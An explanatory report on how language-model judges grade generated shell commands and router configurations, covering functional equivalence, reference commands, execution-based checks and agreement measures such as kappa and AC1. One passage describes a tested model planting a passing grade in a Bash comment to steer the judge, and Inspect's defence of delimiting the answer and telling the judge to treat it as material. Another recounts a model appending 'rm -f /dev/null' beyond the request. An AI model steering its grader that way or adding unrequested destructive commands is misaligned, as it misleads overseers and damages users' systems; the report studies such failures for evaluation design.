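# Agreement between language-model judges when grading generated command-line outputs

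## Why language models are used to grade commands

People now ask language models, such as GPT, Gemini or Claude, to write commands, which are short typed instructions that make a computer or a piece of network equipment do something. Somebody then has to check whether the commands are right, and often a second language model does this by reading each command and grading it. However, different grading models do not always give the same command the same grade.

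Users type such instructions at a command line. When they press Enter, a program called a shell interprets the line and carries it out. The usual shell on Linux systems is Bash. A line normally starts with the name of a utility, a small program with one job, followed by flags and arguments. Flags begin with a hyphen and change what the utility does, while arguments specify what it acts on. In `du -s .`, for example, `du` reports disk usage, `-s` requests a single total, and the dot stands for the current directory. Routers and switches also have command lines, but their commands vary by manufacturer. The lines that determine how such a device behaves are called its configuration.

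All this takes a lot of memorising. In *LLM-Supported Natural Language to Bash Translation*, Westenfelder, Hemberg and colleagues (2025) say that the manual pages can be "cumbersome and confusing", and that the command line is a barrier to beginners and a source of mistakes for everyone else. A model that turns a plain English request into a command removes much of that burden, provided the command works.

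### Two things called command-line output

"Command-line output" can mean either the command that a model writes or the text that a terminal prints after a command runs. Some researchers also ask models to simulate a terminal and produce that text.

*ReconPotBench* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests language models as honeypots, which are decoy machines that look real to intruders and let defenders watch them. The model receives a command and has to produce what a real Linux machine would have printed. GPT-5.4-mini then marks each reply 1 or 0 against output recorded from a physical machine. People also labelled 1,248 of these replies by hand, and GPT-5.4-mini's marks matched theirs on 90.87%. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has models imitate terminals and other software to give AI agents somewhere to practise. In one of the paper's examples, the terminal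 may print nothing when a file called report.txt is deleted, but a later attempt to read the file has to produce an error. The model gpt-5.2 scored each imitation from 1 to 5 on qualities such as format and factuality.

In both projects, the grader can compare the imitated output with a record of what the real system printed. A written command is harder to grade because what matters is its effect, which the text does not show. This report focuses mainly on that harder problem, and it calls the generated command or configuration being graded the *candidate command*.

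### One task, several correct commands

Westenfelder and colleagues give the example of a request to list the files in the /workspace directory that were last accessed over an hour ago. Their answer is `find /workspace -type f -amin +60`. The `find` utility searches a directory, `-type f` limits the search to regular files, and `-amin +60` keeps those last accessed more than sixty minutes ago. Here are four other candidates for the same request.

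| Candidate command | Does it do the task? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| `find /workspace -amin +60 -type f` | Yes | Same two conditions, other way round |
| `find /workspace -type f ! -newerat '1 hour ago'` | Yes | Excludes everything accessed since an hour ago |
| `find /workspace -type f -mmin +60` | No | Looks at when a file's contents last changed |
| `find /workspace -type f -amin -60` | No | Lists files accessed within the last hour |

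A program that requires identical text rejects all four commands, including two that are correct. Looser matching doesn't help much. If the program counts matching characters, each wrong command gets a nearly perfect score because it shares 32 of its 33 characters with the right answer, while the correct command with `-newerat` scores lower than either wrong one.

A grader needs to detect *functional equivalence*, which means that two commands accomplish the same task even if their text or printed output differs. Tasks commonly have more than one solution. When Westenfelder and colleagues built a test set of 300 tasks, they wrote a second correct command for each one. Comparing the commands' output isn't enough either, because correct commands can print different things. For example, a request for the disk usage of the current directory could be satisfied by `du -s .`, which prints a plain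 number, or by `du -d 0 -h`, which prints the amount in readable units.

A 2020 competition on translating English into Bash scored commands by comparing their utilities, the order of the utilities and the number of flags. Westenfelder and colleagues report that this worked better than comparing raw strings. However, it scores `-amin` and `-mmin` the same because it only counts flags. Bash can express any computation, so no general procedure can decide from the text alone whether two commands will do the same thing. Running both commands in a test environment avoids much of this problem, though it requires building the environment. A human expert can also grade the commands, but this is slow and costs money.

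### Judges, references and rubrics

Much the same problem had already arisen in grading other kinds of text. Graders of machine translations and summaries long relied on scores such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and phrases that a text shares with a reference answer. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) write that language models came into use as graders because such scores work poorly on open-ended tasks and human annotators are expensive. A language model may recognise that two differently worded answers mean the same thing, and it can produce an explanation for its grade.

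A *judge* is a language model that grades an output produced by another model or by a person, and the grade it returns is its *verdict*. The person who sets up the judge gives it the task and the candidate command, and may also supply a *reference command*, one already known to accomplish the task, for comparison. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends references particularly where the judge may lack reliable knowledge of its own, as it may for many command-line tools. The judge may also receive a *rubric*, a written list of grading criteria with the credit or deduction for each.

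Verdicts take three forms. A pass-or-fail verdict records only whether the command does the task. A numerical score allows partial credit. In a comparison, the judge sees two answers and picks the better one, sometimes with a tie allowed.

The form of grading changes what counts as disagreement. Suppose a rubric for the `find` task gives one mark for searching the right directory, one for restricting the search to files, and two for the right test of time. One judge gives the candidate with `-mmin` two marks out of four, and a second gives it three, allowing partial credit for the time test. The judges disagree on the score, but if a pass requires full marks, both fail the command. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, point out that pairwise comparison scales poorly because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number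 of systems under test. They also warn that scores for single answers can miss small differences and are likely to shift more than pairwise results when the judge changes.

All of these forms are in current use, and so is grading without a judge. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks language models, combines nine evaluations in its published method, *Intelligence Benchmarking*. In one, a model applies a rubric to answers about long documents. In another, a model checks whether an answer equals the known one. A third compares pieces of office work in pairs. For the 66 terminal tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0, however, the company uses a suite of tests that the result either passes or fails. A judge adds little where good tests already exist, so it is most useful for the many commands that lack them.

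### Repeatability, agreement and validity

People who call a judge "reliable" may mean any of three things, which are easy to confuse.

*Repeatability* is how often one judge gives the same verdict when asked again about the same item. *Agreement* is how often different judges give the same verdict. *Validity* is how well a judge's verdicts match the truth, as found by running the command or asking experts. The candidate with `-mmin` is wrong because it looks at the wrong date, but if a judge passes it five times out of five, the judge is perfectly repeatable on that item. If two more judges pass it too, there is full agreement.

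Agreement between judges is loosely connected to their accuracy. When two judges disagree on a pass-or-fail item, one of them must be wrong. Judges that are usually right must therefore usually agree. If each of two judges is right on 90% of items, at most 20% of items contain a mistake by either, so the two agree on at least 80%. But high agreement doesn't show that judges are accurate, because two judges that share a misconception can give the same wrong grades.

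Measurements show that a judge can be consistent without being accurate, though mostly on material other than commands. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, observe that a judge that always picked the first of two answers would score perfectly on repeatability. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of an AI dental hygiene coach, cites an experiment in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with those of a human panel. Low agreement causes a different problem. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, raises the concern that if judges from different makers diverge, the results depend on an arbitrary choice of judge.

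*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) proposes a way to distinguish a judge's validity from its steadiness. A valid judge should keep its verdict when an edit preserves the meaning of an answer and change it when a minimal edit changes the meaning. In the `find` example, swapping the two conditions preserves the meaning, while turning `+60` into `-60` changes it. Across seven judges and four subject areas, judges that scored 0.945 for steadiness scored only 0.319 for responding to real changes. This is a concern when grading commands, because a single character often determines whether a command is correct.

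Checking a judge's validity takes work, and few studies report doing it. In an analysis of language-generation papers cited by Vaugrante and Hagendorff, fewer than 8% of the studies that used a judge explicitly validated it against human judgment.

### From chat answers to commands

Confidence in using language models as graders dates largely from 2023, when Zheng and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could stand in for human graders. They wrote 80 two-part questions, called MT-Bench, and collected answers from six models. GPT-4 and 58 human experts, mostly graduate students, then compared the answers in pairs. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 85% of comparisons of answers to the first part, while the experts agreed with one another on 81%. Including ties, the figures fall to 66% and 63%. Some of this agreement is due to chance, since two graders choosing at random between two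 answers would agree half the time. A statistic called kappa corrects for this.

These were chat answers rather than commands. The questions included requests for a travel blog post and an explanation of economic indicators, and the experts were stating a preference. Much of the 19% on which humans disagreed was presumably taste, which has little to do with whether `-mmin` finds the right files. The mathematics questions in the same study are closer to commands, and GPT-4 graded them badly. With the standard prompt, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. The failures dropped to 3 of 20 when GPT-4 first worked out its own answer and was then shown that answer as a reference.

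The judges have changed since then. Many papers from 2024 and 2025 used GPT-4o or early Gemini models, which are being retired or are already gone. OpenAI will end standard developer access to GPT-4o on 14 January 2027. Google Cloud retired the last versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash in September 2025 and set 1 June 2026 as the retirement date for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) is accompanied by a ranking of 17 November 2026 in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) also review Gemini 4 Neon and consider it an impressive improvement for Google.

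Stronger judges seem to help more when the question has a right answer. Norman and colleagues ran 21 judges in March and April 2026, from GPT-4o to models that were then new. On the MT-Bench chat comparisons, every judge agreed with the human labels between 79% and 85% of the time, excluding ties, so three years of progress had hardly changed the figure. Agreement probably cannot go much higher, because human graders disagree with each other. On JudgeBench, which has 350 items labeled for objective correctness, GPT-4o matched the label 67% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 matched it 96% of the time. Neither benchmark tests commands, but JudgeBench items, like commands, have a right answer. Poor results for judges in a 2024 paper may therefore be due as much to the judges of that year as to the difficulty of the commands.

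## What the judge sees and how it reaches a verdict

A grade depends on both the judge model and the software around it. Usually a program extracts the candidate command from the tested model's reply, puts it in a prompt, and sends the prompt to the judge. The program then looks for the verdict in the judge's answer and, if the verdict is a score, compares it with a pass mark. Two teams that use the same judge on the same commands can report different grades because they handled one of these steps differently.

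### From a reply to a pass or a fail

Models often surround a command with explanations or Markdown code formatting, and a grader that treats the whole reply as the command will fail a correct answer. Westenfelder and colleagues told their models not to add formatting, but the models often did anyway. The researchers then dropped that instruction and wrote a parser that keeps only the first block of code. The small model Qwen2.5-Coder-3B rose from 26% of tasks correct to 58%, so much of its apparent ignorance of Bash had been a formatting problem. GPT-4o's score hardly changed (74% before, 73% after).

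How the extracted command reaches the shell also affects the result. Tools that run commands on remote machines often put the command inside an extra pair of quotation marks, so that two shells interpret it in turn. For example, `awk '{print $1}' log.txt` prints the first word of every line in a file. If a tool wraps it as `bash -c "awk '{print $1}' log.txt"`, the outer shell normally replaces `$1` with nothing before awk starts, so awk prints whole lines. *QuoteBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran the same model-written commands with and without such a layer on 56 tasks. The layer lowered success by 55 to 73 percentage points in all eight model configurations tested. GPT-5.6-sol's commands, for example, passed 94.6% of the tasks when run directly and 30.4% through the extra layer. When told about the layer in advance, the model wrote different commands and passed 91.1%.

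A judge that reads the text of the awk command should mark it correct, but a test that runs it through the extra layer will fail it, because the two are in effect grading different commands.

The program then assembles the prompt. Inspect, a testing framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), is a fairly typical example. Its default template, set out in UK AISI's *Model Grading*, has slots for the question, the answer, the grading instructions and a criterion, which can be a reference command or a short rubric. Since the model under test writes the answer, it could include text that steers the judge. This is easy in Bash, which ignores anything after a `#`, so a command can carry a comment containing a passing grade and still run normally. Inspect therefore marks the start and end of each slot with a random code, generated after the model has answered, and instructs the judge to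 treat everything between the marks as material to grade.

Prompts also differ in how much reasoning they allow. Inspect's default prompt has the judge reason first and end with a grade, while Westenfelder and colleagues allowed only "true" or "false" as a response. Reasoning is probably more necessary for judging commands than chat, because the judge has to work through each flag in turn. In the 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 made far fewer mistakes grading mathematics when it had first worked out its own answer.

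Inspect then searches the judge's reply for `GRADE: C` (correct) or `GRADE: I` (incorrect) and takes the last match, since an earlier one may be repeated from the candidate's output. Under UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, an item with no readable grade stays unscored and drops out of the average. OpenAI's *Graders*, the guide to a grading service that the company is now retiring, has a different rule for numerical scores, under which anything that isn't a number counts as 0. If a judge passes 72 commands out of 100, fails 18, and gives an unreadable reply on 10, the first rule gives a pass rate of 72 out of 90, or 80%, and the second gives 72%.

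This affects agreement as well as averages. Under the second rule, a judge that often breaks the required format looks stricter than it is, and some of its disagreements with other judges come from formatting errors rather than the commands. Panels need their own rule. Inspect gives an item a grade only when more than half of the whole panel returns that grade. If one of three judges returns an unreadable verdict and the other two disagree, the item gets no grade.

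The score must then be turned into a pass or a fail. In OpenAI's scheme, whoever sets up the judge chooses a score range, such as 0 to 1, and a pass threshold. In one of the company's examples, the judge must give 1 for an exact match with the reference, 0.5 for an answer that is somewhat similar in meaning, and 0 for anything else. The threshold is 0.5, so answers that score 0.5 presumably pass. If the threshold were 0.6, they would fail with the same scores. For commands, even 0.5 would be generous, because `-amin -60` is somewhat similar in meaning to `-amin +60` but lists the wrong files.

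A threshold can hide disagreement between judges, as in the earlier rubric example, or create it. With a pass mark of 0.7, two judges that score a command 0.65 and 0.75 almost agree but return opposite verdicts.

*A Benchmark for Procedural Memory Retrieval in Language Agents* (2025) illustrates how much the choice of cut-off can matter, though on a different task. GPT-5 rated, from 1 to 10, how relevant stored records of past tasks were to a new query. Every query had at least one relevant record at a cut-off of 6, but 15% had none at 8 and half had none at 10. The benchmark uses 6 because higher cut-offs left too few relevant records. That is a sensible way to get a usable dataset, but it doesn't establish that relevance begins at 6.

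### What the judge has to work with

A judge that sees only the task and the candidate command has to work out what the command would do and whether that is what the user asked for. Some prompts make the first step explicit. In *PIPer* (2025), a project that trains models to write setup scripts for software, GPT-4.1 has to imagine running a shell script and predict the exit code (the number by which a program reports success or failure) and how many software imports would still be missing. Its prompt includes a description of the machine, some guidelines and a few graded examples. The researchers also gave the judge tools to explore the software's files, but this did not noticeably improve the models they trained.

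Leaving the task out of the judge's prompt is worse, because whether two commands are functionally equivalent depends on the request. Westenfelder and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 had to score the similarity of two Bash commands without being told what they were for. `du -s .` and `du -d 0 -h`, for example, work equally well for someone who wants to know how full a directory is, but only the first prints a plain number that a script can add up.

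A reference command helps the judge only if it is correct. Westenfelder and colleagues manually checked all 224 tasks in InterCode-Bash, a widely used test set, and counted 67 reference commands that either did not accomplish the task or did not run. A judge that relied on those references would penalise correct candidates. Even with a correct reference, a judge may reject a command merely because it looks different.

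The judge may also see what the two commands printed when run, so it can rely on facts for some of what it would otherwise guess. A judge may instead mark against a rubric, as in *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026), where students lose marks for missing flags, wrong paths or arguments in the wrong order. These materials can be combined. For Bash, the best evidence on what each one adds is about the results of running the commands.

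### What running the commands adds

Westenfelder and colleagues wanted an automatic way to detect functional equivalence. Their 300 tasks, with two correct commands each, gave them 300 equivalent pairs. To get pairs that were not equivalent, they matched each task and its first command with the second command of a task ten rows away, which produced another 300 pairs.

The researchers then tested twelve methods on all 600 pairs. Seven used only the text of the commands, and five used the commands' printed output. The judges always saw the task and both commands, and they also saw both outputs when the method used output. For methods that calculate a similarity score, the researchers counted 0.75 or more as equivalent. Recall is the share of the 300 equivalent pairs that a method accepted, and accuracy is the share of all 600 pairs that it got right.

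| Method | Recall, text only | Accuracy, text only | Recall, with results | Accuracy, with results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU (shared phrases) | 0.39 | 0.69 | not tried | not tried |
| NL2CMD (utilities and flags) | 0.20 | 0.60 | not tried | not tried |
| TF-IDF (shared words, rare ones weighted more) | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Embedding (closeness in meaning) | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
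| Llama 3.1 8B as judge | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4 as judge | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

GPT-4 accepted only about 153 of the 300 correct alternatives when it saw the text alone, and about 273 when it also saw the results. Llama 3.1 8B was close to useless without the results because it rejected nearly every pair, and rejecting every pair would have given an accuracy of 0.50.

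The `du` commands show why the results help so much. When the reference is `du -s .` and the candidate is `du -d 0 -h`, accepting the candidate from its text depends on three facts. The `-d 0` option limits the listing to the top directory, which has the same effect as `-s`. The `-h` option only changes the units, and `du` uses the current directory when the user doesn't name one. A judge that gets any of these wrong may reject a correct command.

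Suppose we run both commands on a directory that takes up 48 megabytes. The first prints `49152`, a count of 1,024-byte blocks, and the second prints `48M`, which is the same amount because 49,152 divided by 1,024 is 48. With these outputs, the judge no longer has to recall what `-d 0` does, but it still has to recognise one quantity in two notations and decide that the task didn't require a particular one. TF-IDF cannot do this because `49152` and `48M` have no word in common.

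Those three judges are now old (the GPT-4 version dates from June 2023), and a current model would very likely recall the flags of `du` better. But running code still seems to have an advantage over reading it. In *DIFUZZI* (2026), judges read a task and two Python or Java programs, then scored how similarly the programs behave. Their scores were compared with the true similarities using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when both rank the pairs in the same order. Across 500 pairs, Kimi K2.5 reached 0.86 and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 0.81, while a tool that runs both programs on generated inputs reached 0.94. These programs are not shell commands, and the gap may be narrower by now because neither judge is among the strongest models of late 2026.

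The accuracy figures for Bash need careful interpretation because the researchers made the non-equivalent pairs by shifting a column by ten rows. This might pair a request for old files with a command that prints the date, which almost any method can reject. From the text alone, GPT-4's precision, the share of accepted pairs that really were equivalent, rounded to 1.00. We can't infer from this whether it would catch `-mmin` in place of `-amin`, since such a pair would appear only by chance. The embedding method's success also suggests that the non-equivalent pairs were easy to reject. That method measures how close two commands are in meaning and would probably rate `-amin +60` and `-amin -60` as very close, yet it beat GPT-4 on text alone, 0.85 to 0.76.

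The rise in recall from 0.51 to 0.91 doesn't have this problem, because recall is measured only on the 300 correct alternatives. People wrote and checked these, so every rejection is a mistake. The experiment is therefore good evidence that seeing results makes a judge reject fewer correct commands, but weak evidence that it helps the judge catch subtly wrong ones.

Results can even hide a subtle error. If every file in the test directory was last read and last changed at the same moment, the searches with `-amin +60` and `-mmin +60` print identical lists, and a judge that compares the lists has no basis for failing the wrong command. Many commands, such as one that moves a file, also print nothing, so the judge can only read the text of the commands unless it is also told what happened to the files. InterCode runs both commands in identical containers (small isolated Linux systems) and separately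 compares which files changed and what they contain. Westenfelder and colleagues replaced only InterCode's comparison of printed text.

They used the embedding of the results, which had scored 0.90, to rank models that write commands, even though it was not their most accurate method. They note that a language-model judge costs more to run and that its verdicts vary, so a benchmark needs several runs.

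### Grading without a reference

Most requests come without a reference command, since a person who already had the right command would not need to ask for one. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Reference-less Automatic Code Validation and Refinement*, Vo, Paulovicks and Sheinin (2025) designed two ways for a judge to grade a command without a reference. Their aim at IBM was to write Bash that repairs faults in computer systems automatically.

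In the first method, a model lists what the task requires and separately writes a full description of what the candidate command does. It then compares the two to check whether the command does everything the task requires and whether the task requires everything the command does.

The second question matters because a command can meet every requirement and still do harm. Westenfelder and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B for a command that removes all empty folders below a certain directory. The model produced a correct `find` command but added `rm -f /dev/null`, which deletes a special file that many programs rely on. The added command corrupted the test system. A judge that checked only the requirements would find that the command meets all of them. Checking each part of the command against the request should expose the extra deletion, because nothing in the request calls for it.

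The second method, which Vo and colleagues call logic representation, translates the candidate into pseudocode, a plain outline of the steps without Bash's punctuation. For the command above, the outline might read: look at everything below the directory, delete each empty folder and print its name, then delete `/dev/null`. The judge checks whether these steps cover the requirements. Taken literally, this check would catch only missing steps, so the judge could accept the command despite the extra deletion.

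To test both methods, Vo and colleagues had an IBM model, Granite-34b-code-instruct, write Bash for 150 tasks. Fifty called for general one-line commands, fifty for one-line system administration commands, and fifty used Bash more as a programming language. The researchers ran all the code, treated the outcome as the truth, and compared it with the verdicts of the judge and of ICE-Score, an earlier method in which a model rates code for usefulness and correctness. Matching in both directions did slightly better than pseudocode, and combining the two often did slightly better again. The largest improvement over ICE-Score was 8%, which would be four commands if it means percentage points on one set of fifty.

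A model can also read the judge's written comparison and try again. On the administration tasks, Llama 3.3 70B got 52% right at first, 64% after reviewing its own work, and 76% after receiving the judge's feedback. On the general tasks, however, it did better after reviewing its own work (74%) than after receiving the judge's feedback (72%).

Westenfelder and colleagues raise a serious objection to grading by description, which they direct at an earlier method called CodeSift. Turning Bash into accurate English is about as hard as turning English into Bash, which is the skill under test. If a judge wrongly believes that `-mmin` checks when a file was last read, it will describe the wrong `find` command that way, and the description will match the task perfectly in both directions. Vo and colleagues accept that their methods depend on the model describing the code correctly. Splitting the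 work into steps can stop a judge from overlooking a requirement, but the judge still has to know what each flag does.

### Checking commands without a judge

The alternative that takes the least work is to check the form of the command. Bash can check a script for syntax errors without running it, and a program called ShellCheck warns of common mistakes. *BashCoder-R1* (2026) reports the share of scripts that pass each of these checks separately from the share that pass functional tests. This is useful because checks of form and tests of function measure different things. Both wrong `find` commands from the earlier example, for instance, are valid Bash. In QuoteBench, ShellCheck flagged only 34.6% of the commands that failed solely because of the extra layer of quotation marks, and it flagged 11.4% of those that still worked with it.

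A more demanding approach is to split the candidate into its parts and compare them with the parts of a reference. *KaliBench* (Li, Suryanto and colleagues, 2026) does this for the security tools of Kali Linux, a version of Linux for security testing. Its program divides the line as a shell would and identifies the tool, its flags with their values, and the remaining arguments. It uses the documentation to identify aliases, so it treats `-d` and `--domain` as the same flag where a tool accepts both, and it ignores the order of the flags. Each matching part earns partial credit, but a candidate is exactly correct only if everything matches. Grading is fast, safe and repeatable because no command has to run.

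Applied to the `find` task, this kind of matching would accept the two conditions in either order and reject both wrong commands. But it would also reject the correct version with `-newerat`, just as it would reject `du -d 0 -h` when the reference is `du -s .`, because an alias table covers different names for the same flag but not different ways of getting the same result. NL2CMD, the older and cruder matcher in the Bash experiment, accepted only 20% of the correct alternatives. Some of the commands marked wrong on KaliBench may therefore work. When models received only the request, with no list of tools and no documentation, GPT-5.6-Sol had the best exact-match score, 61.68%. The partial score for ordinary arguments ignores their order, although copying file A over file B is very different from copying B over A.

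The construction of KaliBench by Li and colleagues shows that a judge can pass invalid commands even when it has the tool's manual. They started from the documentation of 2,372 tools and had Qwen3-Max write some 27,700 requests with matching commands. A first inspection by hand found that more than half of the commands contained options that were misspelled or did not exist, such as `--silent` for `--silence`. The researchers then gave a judge the manual for each tool and told it to reject any command that used undocumented options or did not fulfil the request. When they ran the commands that had passed, 11.95% failed because the tool did not exist or the arguments were invalid. A later review, in which people checked an AI agent's findings, found faults in a further 4.9% of the remaining data, including commands that ran but had input and output the wrong way round. The finished set has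 8,504 pairs covering 1,642 tools.

*Execution-based checks*, which run the command in a test environment and inspect the result, come closest to measuring what users care about. The inspection has to cover more than the exit code, where zero means success. In QuoteBench, Li and colleagues found that between 23.4% and 47.0% of the failing runs ended with an exit code of zero. The damaged awk command from earlier would also exit with zero, since awk runs without an error and prints the wrong output. QuoteBench therefore ignores the exit code and checks the final state: the exact bytes in a file, the arguments a program received, or the history of a code repository.

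Network equipment needs a different kind of inspection because the effect of a configuration may appear on other devices. Politis (2026), in *An Experimental Study on the Functional Correctness of Network Device Configurations*, gives four ways to switch on OSPF, a protocol routers use to share routes, on a Cisco router with four connections. All four have the same effect. One uses a single line covering a broad range of addresses, and another uses four lines, one for each connection. These two score only about 0.55 on a common measure of text similarity, where identical texts score 1.

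Politis instead compared routing tables, which list the networks a router can reach. The Jaccard index, J = |R ∩ G| / |R ∪ G|, is the number of networks in both the correct table (R) and the table produced by the generated configuration (G), divided by the number in either. It is 1 when the tables list the same networks and 0 when they have none in common. Politis asked three free chatbots to configure six emulated routers, each of which had to learn routes to six networks. ChatGPT's configuration scored 1 on every router. Gemini's scored 1 on two routers and 0.33 on the other four, which had learned only two of the six routes. Le Chat's left every router with one route, for a score of about 0.16.

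Politis acknowledges that the check has gaps. The calculation assumes that the generated configuration never adds an unwanted network, which reduces the index to |G| / |R|. If a router had all six correct networks and three unwanted ones, the full index would be 6/9, or 0.67, but the reduced one would be 9/6, or 1.5, which is above a perfect score. Le Chat also used the wrong identifying numbers for the two networks it was connecting. Politis left this error out of the assessment, though an engineer reading the configuration would have marked it down.

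Larger test suites can check more specific behavior. *NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 480 tasks on emulated networks with several devices. After each attempt, hidden tests checked details such as which routes a device announced and whether traffic took the required path. The study also used an F1 score to measure how closely each configuration matched the text of a reference, and for two models this score missed improvements that showed up in the tests. With reasoning mode on, Qwen3-32B passed every test on 42% of tasks, up from 23%, but its F1 barely changed, from 0.684 to 0.682. Reasoning also raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's pass rate from 66% to 79%, while its F1 fell from 0.759 to 0.739.

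Liu and colleagues test for unwanted behaviour only where the task explicitly forbids it, so a configuration could pass every test and still leak routes to a network that should not have them. A judge that reads the whole configuration might detect a problem that the tests don't cover.

The other drawback is the work of setting up an environment with the right files and tools for each task. Mistakes in the setup make correct commands fail. Westenfelder and colleagues found faulty environments in 32 of InterCode's 224 tasks, and they spent more than 100 hours creating and checking their own 300 tasks.

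### Grading imitated terminal output

In ReconPotBench, the test of decoy machines, Wang and colleagues instruct the judge to accept an imitated output if it matches the real one in meaning, kind of information and general form. This lets the judge accept a different process number, which an exact comparison would reject. A separate prompt has the judge check whether details such as addresses and device names stay the same across three commands in a row. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash tied for the most authentic single replies, at 30%, but only 15% and 16% of their sequences were consistent. The judge's verdicts on consistency matched human labels for 97.36% of 416 sequences. However, all of these came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose sequences were consistent only 11% of the time, so a judge that always answered "inconsistent" would probably have matched the labels on nearly nine in ten. There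 is no settled standard for this kind of grading. In *SoK*, a survey of decoys built on language models, Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) found that common metrics were emerging but were not yet widely adopted. They distinguish fidelity to a real system from believability to an attacker, and a comparison with recorded output mainly measures fidelity.

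## How agreement between judges is calculated

When two judges grade the same commands as pass or fail, four counts describe the result: the commands that both judges pass (a), those that only the first judge passes (b), those that only the second passes (c), and those that both fail (d). The commands in b and c are *splits*, items on which the judges do not all give the same verdict. *Percent agreement* is the share of commands that are not splits:

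pₒ = (a + d) / (a + b + c + d)

Percent agreement works for any kind of verdict and is easy to understand. But two judges who pass nearly everything will nearly always agree, even if neither can tell good commands from bad ones.

Jacob Cohen proposed *kappa* (κ), the correction for chance mentioned earlier, in 1960. It is the agreement above what chance would produce, divided by the most that the judges could have gained over chance:

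κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₑ is the share of commands on which the judges would agree if each kept its overall pass rate but assigned its passes at random. For pass rates p₁ and p₂, pₑ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). κ is 1 when the judges always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often. If both judges pass everything, κ is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

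### Two tools in opposite orders

In this invented example, two judges grade 100 commands for a common tool and 100 for an *obscure tool*, meaning one with little public documentation and few public examples. The model that writes the commands usually gets them right for the common tool but often gets them wrong for the obscure one.

| | Common tool | Obscure tool |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges pass | 90 | 46 |
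| Only the first judge passes | 4 | 8 |
| Only the second judge passes | 4 | 8 |
| Both judges fail | 2 | 38 |
| Percent agreement | 92% | 84% |
| Chance level, pₑ | 88.7% | 50.3% |
| κ | 0.29 | 0.68 |

On the common tool, each judge passes 94 of 100 commands. If they chose which commands to pass at random, they would agree on 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06, or 88.7%. They actually agree on 92%, which is 3.3 points above chance out of a possible 11.3, so κ is 0.29. On the obscure tool, each judge passes 54 commands, and they would agree on 50.3% by chance. They actually agree on 84%, which is 33.7 points above chance out of a possible 49.7, so κ is 0.68.

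The judges have higher percent agreement on the common tool but a much higher κ on the obscure one. The two measures rank the tools differently because of *prevalence*, the share of verdicts that fall in one category, such as "correct". When 94% of verdicts are passes, the judges would agree so often by chance that a few disagreements remove most of the possible agreement beyond chance.

The same verdicts can support or contradict the claim that judges disagree more about obscure tools, depending on the measure of agreement. κ does not necessarily give the true ranking, because it also depends on the share of commands that are good. If two judges each grade 95% of commands correctly, on good and bad commands alike, and make their mistakes independently, they agree on 90.5% of commands whatever the mix. But κ is 0.81 when half of the commands are good and 0.45 when 95% are good. Replacing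 the model that writes the commands with a better one could therefore lower κ without any change in the judges.

A fair comparison of two tools needs a similar mix of good and bad commands for each. Researchers who can run the commands could, for example, select 50 that work and 50 that don't for each tool. The tools would then usually rank in the same order by percent agreement and by κ. Otherwise, researchers can publish the four counts so that readers can calculate these and other agreement measures themselves.

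Real judges can show gaps between percent agreement and κ as large as those in the invented examples. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) had small models check whether medical chatbots' answers recommended things like a specialist or a lab test. Two of the judges agreed on 97.58% of answers with a κ of 0.000, because both answered "no" for nearly all of them. On whether an answer advised managing symptoms at home, the same two agreed on only 31.08%, and κ was again 0.000. One answered "yes" almost every time, and the other was much stricter. A κ of zero on its own therefore doesn't show whether two judges agree on nearly every answer or disagree on most of them.

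The gap between percent agreement and κ also occurs with larger models and more balanced data. Norman and colleagues found that percent agreement exceeded κ by 33.8 to 41.3 points for all 21 of their judges on MT-Bench. *A Reproducible Semantic Benchmark for Multivendor DSM-to-CLI Translation* (2026), a study of network commands, attributes its negative κ values to prevalence.

### The dispute over κ and AC1

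Many researchers regard a low κ beside high percent agreement as a defect in κ, and they call it the kappa paradox. The most popular replacement is *AC1*, by the statistician Kilem Gwet. It has the same form as κ but a different chance level. If π is the average of the two judges' pass rates, then:

AC1 = (pₒ − γ) / (1 − γ), where γ = 2π(1 − π)

For the common tool, γ is 2 × 0.94 × 0.06, or 0.113, and AC1 is 0.91. For the obscure tool, γ is 0.497 and AC1 is 0.68. AC1 therefore ranks the tools in the same order as percent agreement does.

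Gwet reasons that a judge guesses only on items it is unsure about. If two judges both pass 90 commands that are plainly right, κ treats most of that agreement as luck, even though it isn't. Gwet takes lopsided verdicts as a sign that the judges guessed little, so γ shrinks as π approaches 0 or 1.

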